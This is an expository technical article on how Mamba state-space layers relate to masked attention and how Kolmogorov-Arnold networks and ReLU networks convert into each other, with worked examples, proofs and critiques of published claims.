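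In Mamba-2, the decay depends on the text. The layer computes a positive step size $\Delta_t$ from the current token and sets $a_t=e^{\Delta_tA}$, where $A$ is a negative number. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, point out that $\Delta_t$ also scales what the layer writes to the state, so a token with a larger step size erases more of the past and enters the state more strongly.

As a result, a token's contribution in the table can differ from its total effect on the output. If the layer had skipped token 2, neither writing to the state nor decaying it at that step, the final state would have been $(2,1)$ and the output 4. Skipping token 2 therefore lowers the output by 2.5, although the table lists its contribution as 3, because token 2 also halved the contribution of token 1. Tokens interact in softmax attention too, but there each token reduces the weights of all the others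 through the denominator, while in Mamba-2 a token's decay weakens only the tokens before it.

Each attention head in a standard transformer has its own queries and keys, whereas the heads in Mamba-2 share a single $B$ and a single $C$, except in versions that divide the heads into a few groups, each with its own $B$ and $C$. Dao and Gu tried several other ways of sharing and found that this one performed best. Heads that share $B$ and $C$ compute the same scores $CB^\top$. They can specialize in which tokens they take in, how long they keep them and which values they carry, but unlike transformer heads, they cannot match queries to keys by different criteria.

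The mask $L$ is 1-semiseparable because it is the matrix of an SSM whose state is a single number and whose $B$ and $C$ are always 1. Other masks are possible, such as one whose weights depend arbitrarily on the distance between two tokens, but Dao and Gu prove that masked attention can run as a recurrence of bounded size only if its mask is semiseparable.

Dao and Gu were interested in the duality as a way to speed up computation. Graphics processors are much faster at multiplying matrices than at running a recurrence step by step. They therefore compute the layer in chunks, as training code for linear attention does. Their implementation runs two to eight times faster than the original Mamba's, with states at least eight times as large.

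### Separate decays give a sum of attentions

Mamba-1, the original Mamba, lets each coordinate of the state decay at its own rate. Its transition is a diagonal matrix with entries $a_{t,1},\dots,a_{t,N}$, so there is no common factor to move to the front. The weight instead becomes a sum over coordinates:

$$M_{ts}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}(a_{t,n}\cdots a_{s+1,n})\;c_{t,n}\,b_{s,n}$$

where $c_{t,n}$ and $b_{s,n}$ are the entries of $C_t$ and $B_s$. Each term is a masked attention with its own mask and with single numbers as queries and keys. Dao and Gu expected the duality to extend to this case, and Hu and colleagues work it out formally.

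In the example, suppose only the first coordinate halves at steps 2 and 3. The state goes from $(2,0)$ to $(1,3)$ and then to $(1.5,4)$, and the output is $1.5+8=9.5$. The attention for the first coordinate gives the three tokens weights of 0.25, 0 and 1, and the attention for the second gives them 0, 2 and 2. The summed weights are 0.25, 2 and 3, and applying them to the values also gives $0.5+6+3=9.5$. Token 2's contribution has not decayed, because its key $(0,1)$ writes only to the second coordinate. In Mamba-1, how much a token's contribution decays depends on which state coordinates it is written to, so one decay factor per pair of tokens is no longer enough.

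Mamba-1 also has more weight tables to inspect than Mamba-2. According to Dao and Gu, each channel of a Mamba-1 layer has its own transitions, whereas a Mamba-2 head usually applies one table to 64 or 128 channels. A layer with 4,096 channels therefore has 4,096 different tables in Mamba-1 and 64 in a Mamba-2 with 64 channels per head. Dao and Gu describe Mamba-2's simpler transition as a slight loss of expressive power for faster training.

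A diagonal SSM can sometimes still be written with a single mask. Hu and colleagues show that this always works when none of the diagonal entries is zero, because the decays can then move into the queries and keys:

$$c'_{t,n}=c_{t,n}\,(a_{1,n}\cdots a_{t,n}),\qquad b'_{s,n}=\frac{b_{s,n}}{a_{1,n}\cdots a_{s,n}}$$

In the product $c'_{t,n}b'_{s,n}$, the factors up to step $s$ cancel and only the decay between $s$ and $t$ remains, so the mask is the plain causal mask. In the example with one shared decay, the keys become $(1,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(4,4)$, and the query becomes $(0.25,0.5)$. The scores are 0.25, 1 and 3, and the contributions are 0.5, 3 and 3, as before.

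The layer determines its table of weights $M$, but not how much of each weight comes from the match between query and key and how much from decay. The transitions of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 are exponentials, which are never zero, so in exact arithmetic both layers are plain linear attention with unusual queries and keys. This makes the equivalence broader but less informative, because the original key $B_s$ is computed at position $s$, while the new key also contains the decays of all the tokens before it. Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, separates the two cases because removing the decay preserves the output but may make the layer's reads and writes depend on the entire text so far. The new keys also grow without limit. If the state halves at every step, the key at position 100 is about $10^{30}$ times its original size. For a researcher who wants to know what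 a key represents, the form with one mask per coordinate is more useful, even though it has more parts.

### When no single mask works

Hu and colleagues also found exactly when an SSM can be written as attention with a single mask. They call a column $s$ of $M$ "new" if its entries from the diagonal down are not a linear combination of the same rows of earlier columns. This means that token $s$ adds something to the state that affects later outputs and is not a combination of what earlier tokens left there. An SSM with a state of size $N$ has an attention form with $N$-dimensional queries and keys and one mask made of accumulated decays, like $L$, if and only if its matrix splits into blocks along the diagonal that contain all the nonzero entries and have at most $N$ new columns each.

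A state has $N$ independent directions, and an invertible transition never frees a direction that earlier tokens have filled, so there can be at most $N$ new columns. A shared decay of exactly zero frees all the directions at once and starts a new block. The condition can fail when the layer erases only part of its state.

Hu and colleagues give an example that is easy to build with two coordinates. The layer returns each input unchanged, except that the last output also includes the first input. One coordinate stores the first input and never decays. The other holds the current input, and the layer clears it completely at every step. For four tokens, the matrix is

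$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that $M=L\circ QK^\top$ with two-dimensional queries and keys. The 1 in the lower left corner is the product of a score and all the decays, so no decay is zero. Every zero below the diagonal must therefore come from a zero score, while the scores on the diagonal cannot be zero. The first three rows and columns of $QK^\top$ then form a triangular matrix with a nonzero diagonal, which has rank 3. This is impossible, because two-dimensional queries and keys give $QK^\top$ rank at most 2. With $T$ tokens, the same argument requires rank at least $T-1$, so queries and keys of any fixed size also fail once the text is long enough.

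The decays in a trained Mamba layer are never exactly zero, but they can be small enough to almost clear some coordinates of the state while preserving others. The layer can then still be written with a single mask in theory, but the rescaled keys become so large that this form is useless in practice.

Some recurrent layers, such as DeltaNet, have transitions that mix coordinates. These layers also have a matrix $M$, but Rochau shows that in general no fixed change of basis makes all of DeltaNet's transitions diagonal.

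### Why softmax attention is outside the theorem

Dao and Gu state in a footnote that their connections "only relate to certain flavors of attention". The connections do not cover standard softmax attention, for two related reasons.

The recurrent form needs a feature map of finite length, and the exponential has none. For single numbers $q$ and $k$, its series is

$$e^{qk}=1+qk+\frac{(qk)^2}{2}+\frac{(qk)^3}{6}+\cdots$$

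Each term is a function of $q$ times a function of $k$, so the feature map turns $q$ into the infinite list $(1,q,q^2/\sqrt2,q^3/\sqrt6,\dots)$ and does the same for $k$. The state would need an entry for each term, and if $q$ and $k$ are vectors, terms of higher degree need more entries. For queries and keys of dimension 64, the third-degree term alone needs $64^3=262{,}144$ products.

Researchers have proposed shorter feature maps that approximate the exponential, including Random Feature Attention and Performer. Dao and Gu tried several of these in Mamba-2, but none improved the model enough to be adopted.

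The rank condition rules out every way of making the conversion, not just the one ruled out by the series, because any SSM with $N$ numbers in its state has an $N$-semiseparable matrix. Hu and colleagues give an example where the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $i\times j$. The score matrix has rank 1 because every row is a multiple of $(1,2,3,\dots)$. After the exponential, row $i$ contains successive powers of $e^i$. A matrix whose rows are successive powers of different positive numbers (a Vandermonde matrix) has full rank, and it keeps full rank when the softmax divides each row by a number.

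In the smallest case, rows 3 and 4 have scores 3, 6 and 4, 8 in columns 1 and 2, so the second entry is twice the first in both rows. After the exponential, the second entry is $e^3$ times the first in row 3 and $e^4$ times the first in row 4, so the rows are no longer multiples of each other and the rank rises from 1 to 2. With $2N+1$ tokens, the matrix has a block on or below the diagonal with rank $N+1$, more than a state of size $N$ allows. If the state has 128 numbers per channel, 257 tokens are enough to exceed this limit. A larger state only raises the length at which the match fails. Hu and colleagues note that Sieber and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion in 2024 using dynamical systems theory.

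This example proves that the two layers are not exactly equal, but it is weak evidence that they behave differently. In row $i$, the weights shrink by a factor of $e^i$ with each step back. From the tenth token on, more than 99.99 percent of the weight is on the current token, so a very small SSM that returns its current input would produce nearly the same output.

A better test is a head that retrieves a different earlier token at each position. Suppose the first 1,000 tokens of a text contain facts, and the head looks up a different one at each of the next 1,000 positions. The block of weights between the two halves is then close to an identity matrix with its rows reordered. The best rank-128 approximation of such a matrix has a squared error of 872, compared with 1,000 for a matrix of zeros, so a small state cannot closely reproduce these weights. The model's predictions may suffer less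 than this error suggests, since they do not always require exact retrieval.

Lahoti and colleagues found a pattern consistent with the rank limit when they trained a transformer, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. On FDA, a test of extracting information from documents, the transformer scored 58.4, Mamba-2 23.7 and Mamba-3 23.4. The scores were much closer on TQA, a question-answering test, at 67.5, 64.3 and 64.5 respectively. These results do not measure the rank limit directly, because ordinary training can leave much of a state's capacity unused. Lahoti and colleagues expect developers to use state-space layers mainly in hybrid models, which also contain some softmax attention.

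### The rest of a Mamba block

The theorem covers the step from $x$ to $y$, but a Mamba-2 block does more than this. It takes a vector $u$ from the residual stream at each position and computes

$$\mathrm{out}=W_o\;\mathrm{norm}\Big(\mathrm{SSM}\big(\mathrm{conv}(W_xu)\big)\circ\phi(W_zu)\Big)$$

Here $\mathrm{conv}$ is a short convolution over neighboring positions (usually followed by a nonlinearity), $\phi(W_zu)$ is a gate, and $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the result. Dao and Gu added the normalization because larger models were unstable without it. Mamba-1 has the convolution and the gate but lacks this normalization.

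These additions complicate the table of weights. As in DeltaNet, the convolution makes a weight on position $s$ partly a weight on the tokens just before it. The gate multiplies each channel of the output at position $t$ by a number. This preserves the relative contributions of the earlier tokens within the channel, but it can switch the channel off completely, and the weights before the gate would not show that.

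Normalization is harder to handle because it divides the output by a quantity that depends on all the contributions together. If one contribution grows, the normalization scales the others down. For a given text, a researcher can still split the output exactly into contributions by holding this divisor fixed at its observed value. But the split does not predict what would happen if one contribution changed, because the divisor would change too.

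### Rotating states in Mamba-3

Mamba-3 changes the transition again. It groups the coordinates of the state into pairs and rotates each pair at every step by an angle that the layer computes from the current token. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) describes the difference geometrically: between writes, the state of a Mamba-2 head shrinks but keeps its direction, while a Mamba-3 state can also turn. Lahoti and colleagues derive the rotation from an SSM with complex numbers in its state, since multiplying by a complex number both scales and rotates. If $R_t$ is the matrix of all the rotations at step $t$, the three generations compare as follows:

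| Layer | What one step does to the state | Weight of token $s$ at step $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | shrinks each coordinate by its own factor | $\sum_n c_{t,n}\,b_{s,n}\prod_{r=s+1}^{t}a_{r,n}$ |
| Mamba-2 | shrinks all coordinates by one factor | $C_t^\top B_s\prod_{r=s+1}^{t}a_r$ |
| Mamba-3 (rotation only) | shrinks by one factor and rotates pairs | $C_t^\top R_t\cdots R_{s+1}B_s\prod_{r=s+1}^{t}a_r$ |

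Many transformers encode position with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so their score depends on the distance between the two tokens. Lahoti and colleagues prove that the rotating SSM is equivalent to an SSM with a single shared decay whose $B$ and $C$ are rotated in this way. In Mamba-3, however, each token sets its own angle, so a score depends on the sum of the angles between $s$ and $t$, and therefore on which tokens came in between. As in the rewriting without decay, the rotated keys depend on the whole text so far, but they do not grow, because rotations preserve length.

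With rotations, the layer can count in cycles. To decide whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of 1s, it can rotate a pair of coordinates by 180 degrees for each 1 and leave the pair unchanged for each 0. Each 1 then flips the sign of every earlier token's contribution. In Mamba-2, all decay factors are positive, so later tokens can weaken a contribution but cannot reverse its sign.

Lahoti and colleagues trained models on short sequences and tested them on longer ones. Mamba-3 reached a scaled accuracy of 100 percent, while Mamba-2 stayed at chance level, with 0.9 percent. Mamba-3 also failed when they removed the rotations (2.3 percent) or replaced them with the fixed angles of ordinary RoPE (1.6 percent), so the improvement comes from letting the tokens set the angles.

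Mamba-3 also moves some of the surrounding block into the part that the theorem covers. At each step, it writes a mixture of the current and the previous input:

$$h_t=\alpha_th_{t-1}+\beta_tB_{t-1}x_{t-1}+\gamma_tB_tx_t$$

This equation leaves out the rotations. The decay is $\alpha_t$, and the layer computes $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_t$ from the text. The added term works like a convolution over two positions. In attention form, it changes the mask to the mask of accumulated decays times a matrix whose only nonzero entries are on the diagonal and just below it. Lahoti and colleagues found that this term, together with learned constants added to $B$ and $C$, makes the separate short convolution unnecessary. Their model with 440 million parameters reached a perplexity of 15.72 without the convolution and 15.85 with it.

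Mamba-3 also moves the normalization, applying it to $B$ and $C$ before the recurrence, much as many recent transformers normalize queries and keys. It keeps the gate, but the pure model does not need the normalization after it. In hybrid models with softmax layers, Lahoti and colleagues found that normalizing the output was still important for retrieving information from texts longer than those in training.

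## Proofs that convert Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and ReLU networks into each other

A piecewise linear curve is a sum of hinges, functions that are flat on one side of a point and a sloped line on the other. A ReLU neuron computes a hinge, so a KAN with piecewise linear edge functions can be converted into a ReLU network. The opposite conversion is simpler, because a ReLU network is already a KAN if its nodes are drawn in a different place. Schoots and colleagues prove both directions, though the converted network can be far larger than the original.

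### From a ReLU network to a KAN

A ReLU network becomes a KAN whose nodes are the values just before each ReLU. A node with value $s_i$ contributes $W_{ji}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s_i)$ to node $j$ of the next layer, so this scaled ReLU is the edge function, and node $j$ sums its inputs. No ReLU precedes the first weight matrix, so the first layer's edge functions are linear. Each bias is added to one of the edge functions leading into its node. The KAN has the same depth and width as the ReLU network and computes the same function. The construction also works for any other coordinatewise nonlinearity, which then replaces ReLU in the edge functions.

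For example, a ReLU network with two hidden neurons can compute the distance between two numbers:

$$|x_1-x_2|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

The corresponding KAN has two hidden nodes and six edges. The four edges into the hidden nodes carry the linear functions $x_1$, $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_2$, and the two edges to the output each carry $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$.

Schoots and colleagues count only four extra parameters per neuron for this conversion, which is right if the KAN stores the shape of the ReLU once for each node. But a KAN normally stores a separate curve for each edge, and by the formula they use for KANs elsewhere in the paper, a curve with two segments takes four numbers. A layer from 100 nodes to 100 nodes then takes 40,000 numbers, compared with 10,000 weights and 100 biases in the ReLU network.

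Wang, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs*, had already proved a version for KANs with B-splines, the bump-shaped functions that Liu and colleagues combine to form their edge functions. It covers all networks with the activation $\sigma_k(x)=\max(0,x)^k$, which is ReLU when $k=1$. The resulting KAN has the same width and at most twice the depth, because the proof uses one KAN layer for each matrix and another for each nonlinearity. Two grid intervals per edge are enough.

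This version holds only for inputs from a bounded region, because a spline uses a finite grid. For $k=1$, a B-spline is a hat function, which equals 1 at its own grid point, falls linearly to 0 at the two neighboring points and is 0 beyond them. On a grid with points $-R$, $0$ and $R$, multiplying the hat centered at $R$ by $R$ gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for $x$ from $-R$ to $R$. Beyond $R$, the product decreases. With $R=10$, for example, the KAN gives 9 instead of 11 at $x=11$, so $R$ has to exceed every value that any neuron takes.

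In *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2026) restate this theorem but explain it misleadingly. They say the edge function from input $j$ to hidden node $i$ approximates $\sigma_k(w_{ij}x_j+b_i)$, which would apply the nonlinearity before the sum. In the proof, these edge functions are straight lines and the nonlinearity comes after the sum. Applying the nonlinearity first can lose information. For the inputs $(2,-1)$ and $(2,-3)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ is 1 and 0, but $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is 2 both times, so no later layer could recover the difference.

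### One edge function as a sum of ReLUs

The other direction starts from a single edge. Let $\phi$ be a continuous curve made of straight segments with slopes $a_1,a_2,\dots$ and breakpoints $b_1<b_2<\cdots$, and let $\phi(x)=a_1x+c$ on the first segment. The easiest place to start is the first breakpoint, where the curve has the value $c+a_1b_1$. To the right it continues with slope $a_2$, and at each further breakpoint the slope changes by $a_{i+1}-a_i$. To the left it continues with slope $a_1$ forever. Each of these instructions is one hinge:

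$$\phi(x)=c+a_1b_1+a_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b_1)-a_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b_1-x)+\sum_{i\ge2}(a_{i+1}-a_i)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b_i)$$

To the left of $b_1$, only $\mathrm{ReLU}(b_1-x)$ is active, and the formula gives $c+a_1b_1-a_1(b_1-x)=a_1x+c$, as required. Between $b_1$ and $b_2$ it gives $c+a_1b_1+a_2(x-b_1)$, and each later breakpoint adds its change in slope. The formula holds on the whole line and uses one ReLU per segment.

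The proof in the March 2025 text of Schoots and colleagues' paper contains a mistake at this point. Their Lemma 1 also uses one neuron per segment, but it multiplies the input by the slopes before the ReLU and then adds the results with weight 1. For $\min(x,1)$, which has the slopes 1 and 0, the breakpoint 1 and $c=0$, this gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)$$

At $x=2$ the result is 2 instead of 1. The slope has to fall by 1 at the breakpoint, but a negative factor inside a ReLU only switches the side of the breakpoint on which the ReLU is nonzero. It doesn't reduce the slope there.

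Besides moving the slopes outside the ReLU, repairing the lemma requires a hinge that opens to the left for the first segment. If every hinge opens to the right, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b)$ does, their sum is constant far to the left, so it cannot equal $\min(x,1)$, which keeps decreasing as $x$ decreases. With the left-opening hinge, the formula above for $\min(x,1)$ reduces to $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which correctly gives 1 at $x=2$ and −3 at $x=-3$.

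Noorizadegan and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping a separate linear term, $a_1x$, next to the ReLUs. Their formula is correct on the whole line, but an ordinary ReLU layer has no linear neurons. Replacing $a_1x$ with $a_1\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-a_1\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ makes the total one neuron larger than the number of segments. The formula that starts at $b_1$ needs one neuron fewer, so the sizes in Schoots and colleagues' theorem do not change. The only exception is an edge function that is a single straight line, which has no breakpoint to start from and takes two neurons. This does not affect the bound for KANs whose edge functions may have two or more segments.

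### The size of the converted network

A whole KAN layer can be converted by placing the neurons for all its edges in a single hidden layer and summing the contributions to each output node. A layer with two inputs and two outputs has four edges, so if each edge function has two segments, the hidden layer has eight neurons. But if the two edge functions leaving each input share a breakpoint $b$, both can use $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-x)$ with different weights, and four neurons are enough.

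In a deeper KAN, no nonlinearity separates the linear map that forms the nodes of one layer from the linear map that feeds the neurons of the next, so one can multiply the two into a single matrix. A KAN with $L$ layers therefore becomes a ReLU network with only $L+1$ layers.

The multiplication has a price. Between two of the small layers without shared breakpoints, the merged matrix has $8\times8=64$ entries. Each of the eight neurons in the second layer reads one KAN node, with a weight of 1 or −1, and each node is a sum over the four neurons that belong to its two incoming edges. A row of the merged matrix for a neuron that reads the first node is therefore

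$$\pm\big(-a_1,\;a_2,\;-a_1',\;a_2',\;0,\;0,\;0,\;0\big)$$

where $a_1,a_2$ and $a_1',a_2'$ are the slopes of the two edge functions that lead to this node. Four rows look like this, and the other four have their nonzero entries on the right. The matrix has 32 nonzero entries, but only eight different magnitudes occur among them, namely the slopes of the four edge functions. The same argument works for any width $W$ and any number of segments $s$ per edge:

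| Merged matrix between two hidden layers | In general | $W=2$, $s=2$ | $W=5$, $s=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | $s^2W^4$ | 64 | 10,000 |
| Nonzero entries | $s^2W^3$ | 32 | 2,000 |
| Different magnitudes | $sW^2$ | 8 | 100 |

The table shows why the literature gives such different figures for how much this conversion enlarges a network. Schoots and colleagues state that it adds no nonzero parameters. They count $sW^2$ nonzero parameters in each weight matrix, as in the table's last row. This is correct if one counts repeated numbers once, or leaves the two linear maps unmerged and ignores the weights of 1 and −1. It is wrong for the merged network with $L+1$ layers in their theorem, whose matrices have $sW$ times as many nonzero entries.

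Noorizadegan and colleagues give $O(G^2W^4L)$ parameters for the converted network and $O(GW^2L)$ for the KAN, where $G$ is the number of grid intervals. These are the first and last rows with $G$ in place of $s$, multiplied by the number of layers $L$. They conclude that KANs use parameters more efficiently.

Wang and colleagues, who are more careful, proved the theorem behind these figures. A KAN of width $W$ and depth $L$ with splines of degree $k$ equals a network with activation $\sigma_k$, width $(G+2k+1)W^2$ and depth at most $2L$. For cubic splines with five grid intervals and a width of 5, a KAN layer has 200 spline coefficients, whereas the merged matrix between two hidden layers has 90,000 entries. Wang and colleagues show that the width cannot be smaller if every edge has its own grid and each KAN layer becomes a single hidden layer. They do not know whether a deeper network could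 be smaller. The theorem gives the size of one translation, so it does not show that ordinary networks need this many parameters for the same function.

Wang and colleagues say in their abstract that the increase is a factor of the grid size $G$, but the two counts differ by a factor of $GW^2$. The factor of $G$ is right if all edges leaving a node share a grid, because a layer then needs about $GW$ neurons and the matrix has about $G^2W^2$ entries instead of $GW^2$ coefficients.

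Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, count every weight and constant in the merged network and find that the total grows at most quadratically with the number of KAN parameters. They point out that counting nonzero parameters gives a different answer, because a structured conversion in *PowerMLP* (2024) preserves that number under its own way of counting.

The merged matrix still contains the structure of the KAN. In the small example, each row is a multiple of one of two vectors, so the matrix has rank 2, the number of KAN nodes between the layers. A researcher given only the ReLU network could tell from the rank that everything passes through two numbers. The values of the KAN nodes are weighted sums of neuron activations, so an analysis that looks at one neuron at a time would miss them.

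Schoots and colleagues see a practical use for this direction, because researchers have developed many tools for ReLU networks, including some that compute the regions of input space on which a network is linear. They also argue that a KAN can have more such regions per parameter than a ReLU network, but they compare upper bounds, and their bound for KANs is loose. For the layer with two inputs, two outputs and two segments per edge, it allows 16 regions. Each input axis has two breakpoints, which cut it into at most three intervals, so there can be at most nine regions.

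### Splines and the SiLU term

Most KANs use edge functions that are not piecewise linear, such as the cubic splines of Liu and colleagues. A ReLU network can approximate a cubic spline as closely as desired, but it computes only piecewise linear functions, so it cannot equal the spline unless the spline is also piecewise linear. An exact conversion therefore needs a different kind of network, either one with the activation $\sigma_3$ or, as Schoots and colleagues propose in an appendix, one that follows its ReLUs with powers of different degrees.

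A single power is enough because two neighboring pieces of a degree-$k$ spline agree at their breakpoint $b$ in value and in their first $k-1$ derivatives. Their difference is a polynomial of degree at most $k$ that vanishes at $b$ together with these derivatives, so it is a multiple of $(x-b)^k$. The spline therefore gains a multiple of $\sigma_k(x-b)$ at each breakpoint. For $k=1$, the coefficient is the change of slope from the piecewise linear case. A B-spline is zero to the left of its first breakpoint, so it needs no terms of the form $\sigma_k(b-x)$.

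For example, the cubic B-spline on the grid points 0 to 4 is

$$B(x)=\tfrac16\big[\sigma_3(x)-4\sigma_3(x-1)+6\sigma_3(x-2)-4\sigma_3(x-3)+\sigma_3(x-4)\big]$$

The curve rises to $\tfrac23$ at $x=2$ and returns to 0 at $x=4$, where the five terms in the bracket are 64, −108, 48, −4 and 0. Beyond that point the terms still sum to exactly 0, but each keeps growing in size. At $x=100$, the largest is about 5.6 million. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers of that size to the nearest half, so the rounding error is comparable to the height of the curve. As with the diagonal form of S4, a conversion that is exact in algebra can fail on a computer. *TruKAN* (2026) warns of such problems when converting PowerMLP, a network built on these powers, back to a KAN.

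The edge functions in standard KANs also contain a term that no network of this kind can reproduce:

$$\phi(x)=w_b\,\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}+w_s\,\mathrm{spline}(x)$$

Liu and colleagues added the first function, SiLU, to make training easier. It is not a polynomial on any interval, whereas a network with the activation $\sigma_k$ is piecewise polynomial. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that $w_b=0$ on every edge, and Ni and colleagues also exclude the SiLU term. A KAN trained with the usual formula does not normally meet this condition. But a feedforward network that may also use SiLU neurons needs only one more neuron per KAN node to include the term, because all edges that leave a node apply SiLU to the same number.

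A variant's name does not settle which conversion applies to it. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU-KAN*, build their edge functions only from ReLUs, but they multiply two of them and square the product:

$$R(x)=\frac{16}{(e-s)^4}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(e-x)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-s)\big]^2$$

This is a smooth bump between $s$ and $e$, not a piecewise linear curve, so Schoots and colleagues' theorem does not cover it. But an exact conversion exists for a network with squared ReLUs. With the midpoint $m=(s+e)/2$ and half the width $r=(e-s)/2$, the bump equals

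$$R(x)=\frac1{r^4}\,\sigma_2\big(r^2-\sigma_2(x-m)-\sigma_2(m-x)\big)$$

which takes three neurons in two hidden layers.

Exact conversions can also be used to transfer theorems from one architecture to the other. Liu and colleagues present KANs as a way to beat the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in the number of parameters a model needs as the number of inputs increases, but their result assumes that the function has a smooth KAN representation. Ni and colleagues drop this assumption and consider all functions of $d$ variables on the unit cube whose values and derivatives up to order $n$ are at most 1. To approximate every one of them within $\varepsilon$, a network with the activation $\sigma_k$ needs at least a constant times $\varepsilon^{-d/(2n)}$ parameters. A KAN with $P$ spline coefficients can be converted into such a network with at most a constant times $P^2$ parameters,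 so $P$ must be at least a constant times $\varepsilon^{-d/(4n)}$. Below a certain error, the required $P$ therefore grows exponentially with $d$. In the opposite direction, Wang and colleagues use their conversion to transfer known approximation rates for very deep ordinary networks to KANs.

### Why the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem does not promise readable functions

The theorem that gave KANs their name seems to offer a stronger reason to expect readable networks. It grew out of a question that David Hilbert posed in 1900: whether every continuous function of three variables is a combination of continuous functions of two. Hilbert expected the answer to be no. In 1957 Vladimir Arnold proved that the answer is yes, and Andrey Kolmogorov proved the stronger result behind KANs:

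$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{q=0}^{2n}\Phi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^n\phi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big)$$

For a function of two variables, this means ten inner functions $\phi_{q,p}$ and five outer functions $\Phi_q$.

For each $n$, Kolmogorov's theorem provides one set of inner functions that works for every continuous function $f$ of $n$ variables. A researcher who plotted them would see the same curves whether $f$ was a sum, a product or a model of the weather. Everything specific to $f$ is in the outer functions, and George Lorentz showed in 1962 that a single outer function can replace them all.

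This is possible because the inner functions encode the position of the input as one number, which the outer function then decodes. In a simplified version with two-digit decimals, interleaving the digits of $x_1=0.37$ and $x_2=0.52$ gives the code 0.3572. The code is the sum of a function of $x_1$, which contributes 0.3070, and a function of $x_2$, which contributes 0.0502. Any function of the two inputs can then be written as a function of the code alone.

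Suppose that $f$ is $x_1+x_2$. The code 0.3599 stands for 0.39 and 0.59, so the outer function has to return 0.98. The next code, 0.3600, stands for 0.30 and 0.60, so it has to return 0.90. The outer function's graph is therefore jagged and looks nothing like addition, although two straight lines could represent the same $f$. Kolmogorov's construction is subtler because its functions have to be continuous, and it needs the $2n+1$ terms to avoid the jumps of this code. But it also works by separating small cubes of the input space and sending them to different numbers.

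Smoother inner functions would not solve the problem. Noorizadegan and colleagues recount that Vitushkin and Henkin proved that inner functions that work for every $f$ cannot all have continuous derivatives. At best, their steepness can be limited. Ni and colleagues cite a result by Schmidt-Hieber that the outer functions can also be highly irregular, even if $f$ is smooth.

Unlike the construction in the theorem, a KAN has smooth inner functions that adapt to the data, and it can have any width and depth. These differences may make a trained KAN readable, but they also mean that the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem guarantees only that a function has some representation by curves and sums, and the one in the proof is close to a lookup table. Whether a simple representation exists depends on the function.

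### Converting a network in order to read it

Schoots and colleagues' proposal to train a ReLU network and convert it afterwards has a practical motive, because Liu and colleagues found that KANs typically take ten times as long to train as MLPs with the same number of parameters. Schoots and colleagues report no experiment on the proposal, and their construction gives a strong reason to doubt it. For a layer from 100 nodes to 100 nodes, the converted KAN has 10,000 plots of scaled ReLUs, each showing only one weight.

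In a KAN trained directly, one edge leaving a node can have a rising curve and another a wave. In a converted network, all curves that leave a node have the same shape and differ only in scale. *Leveraging KANs for Expedient Training of Multichannel MLPs* (2025) describes this restriction algebraically. A KAN layer has a separate weight for each combination of input node, output node and grid point, while in an MLP layer these weights factorize. With the same number of hidden nodes, the MLP is therefore less expressive, although it has fewer parameters. The conversion produces only these restricted KANs, whose edge functions vary too little to be worth plotting.

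Converting a readable KAN to a ReLU network and back can produce a KAN that is hard to read. If a KAN has one input, one output and a single edge function with four segments, one plot shows everything it does. The corresponding ReLU network has four hidden neurons. Converting it back gives a KAN with four hidden nodes and eight edges, four of them straight lines and four of them multiples of ReLU. This KAN computes the same function, but none of its edges shows the original curve. After the same two conversions, a larger KAN of width $n$ with $k+1$ segments per edge becomes one layer deeper and up to $n^2(k+1)$ wide, with at most two segments per edge.

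To recover the original curve, one has to notice that the four hidden nodes all depend on the same number and merge them. Merging could also simplify some converted ReLU networks. In the network for $|x_1-x_2|$, the two neurons receive $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$, which differ only in sign. A KAN can replace them with a single node $s=x_1-x_2$ and one edge function, $|s|$, reducing the number of edges from six to three. In general, neurons in the same layer can share a KAN node if their weight vectors are multiples of each other. Each edge leaving that node then carries a curve with several segments.

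Such a merger makes the network easier to interpret, because one V-shaped curve is easier to understand than two hinges that meet. But it relies on parallel weight vectors in the ReLU network, which a researcher could have found by comparing the rows of its first weight matrix. If no two weight vectors are parallel, no exact merger is possible. Merging vectors that are only nearly parallel changes the function, so the result only approximates the original network.

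*TruKAN* describes the loss of the spline form as a drawback of PowerMLP, since a trained PowerMLP does not display what it has learned as curves that a person can read. It treats conversion back to a KAN as a possible remedy. This is more plausible for a network that was originally a KAN, because the conversion then restores curves that existed before, provided that one also undoes the splitting of edges into neurons.

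The proposal also assumes that it does not matter which form a network is trained in. For KANs with fixed grids, *Multilevel Training for Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (2026) proves that a spline layer equals an MLP layer with several weights per connection, and that an invertible matrix $A$ turns one set of weights into the other. The two forms can express the same functions, but gradient descent updates them differently. If the ReLU weights are $w=Ac$, where $c$ are the spline weights, a gradient step on $c$ changes $w$ along $AA^\top\nabla_w$ instead of $\nabla_w$. The two directions agree in general only if $A$ preserves lengths and angles, up to a common scale.

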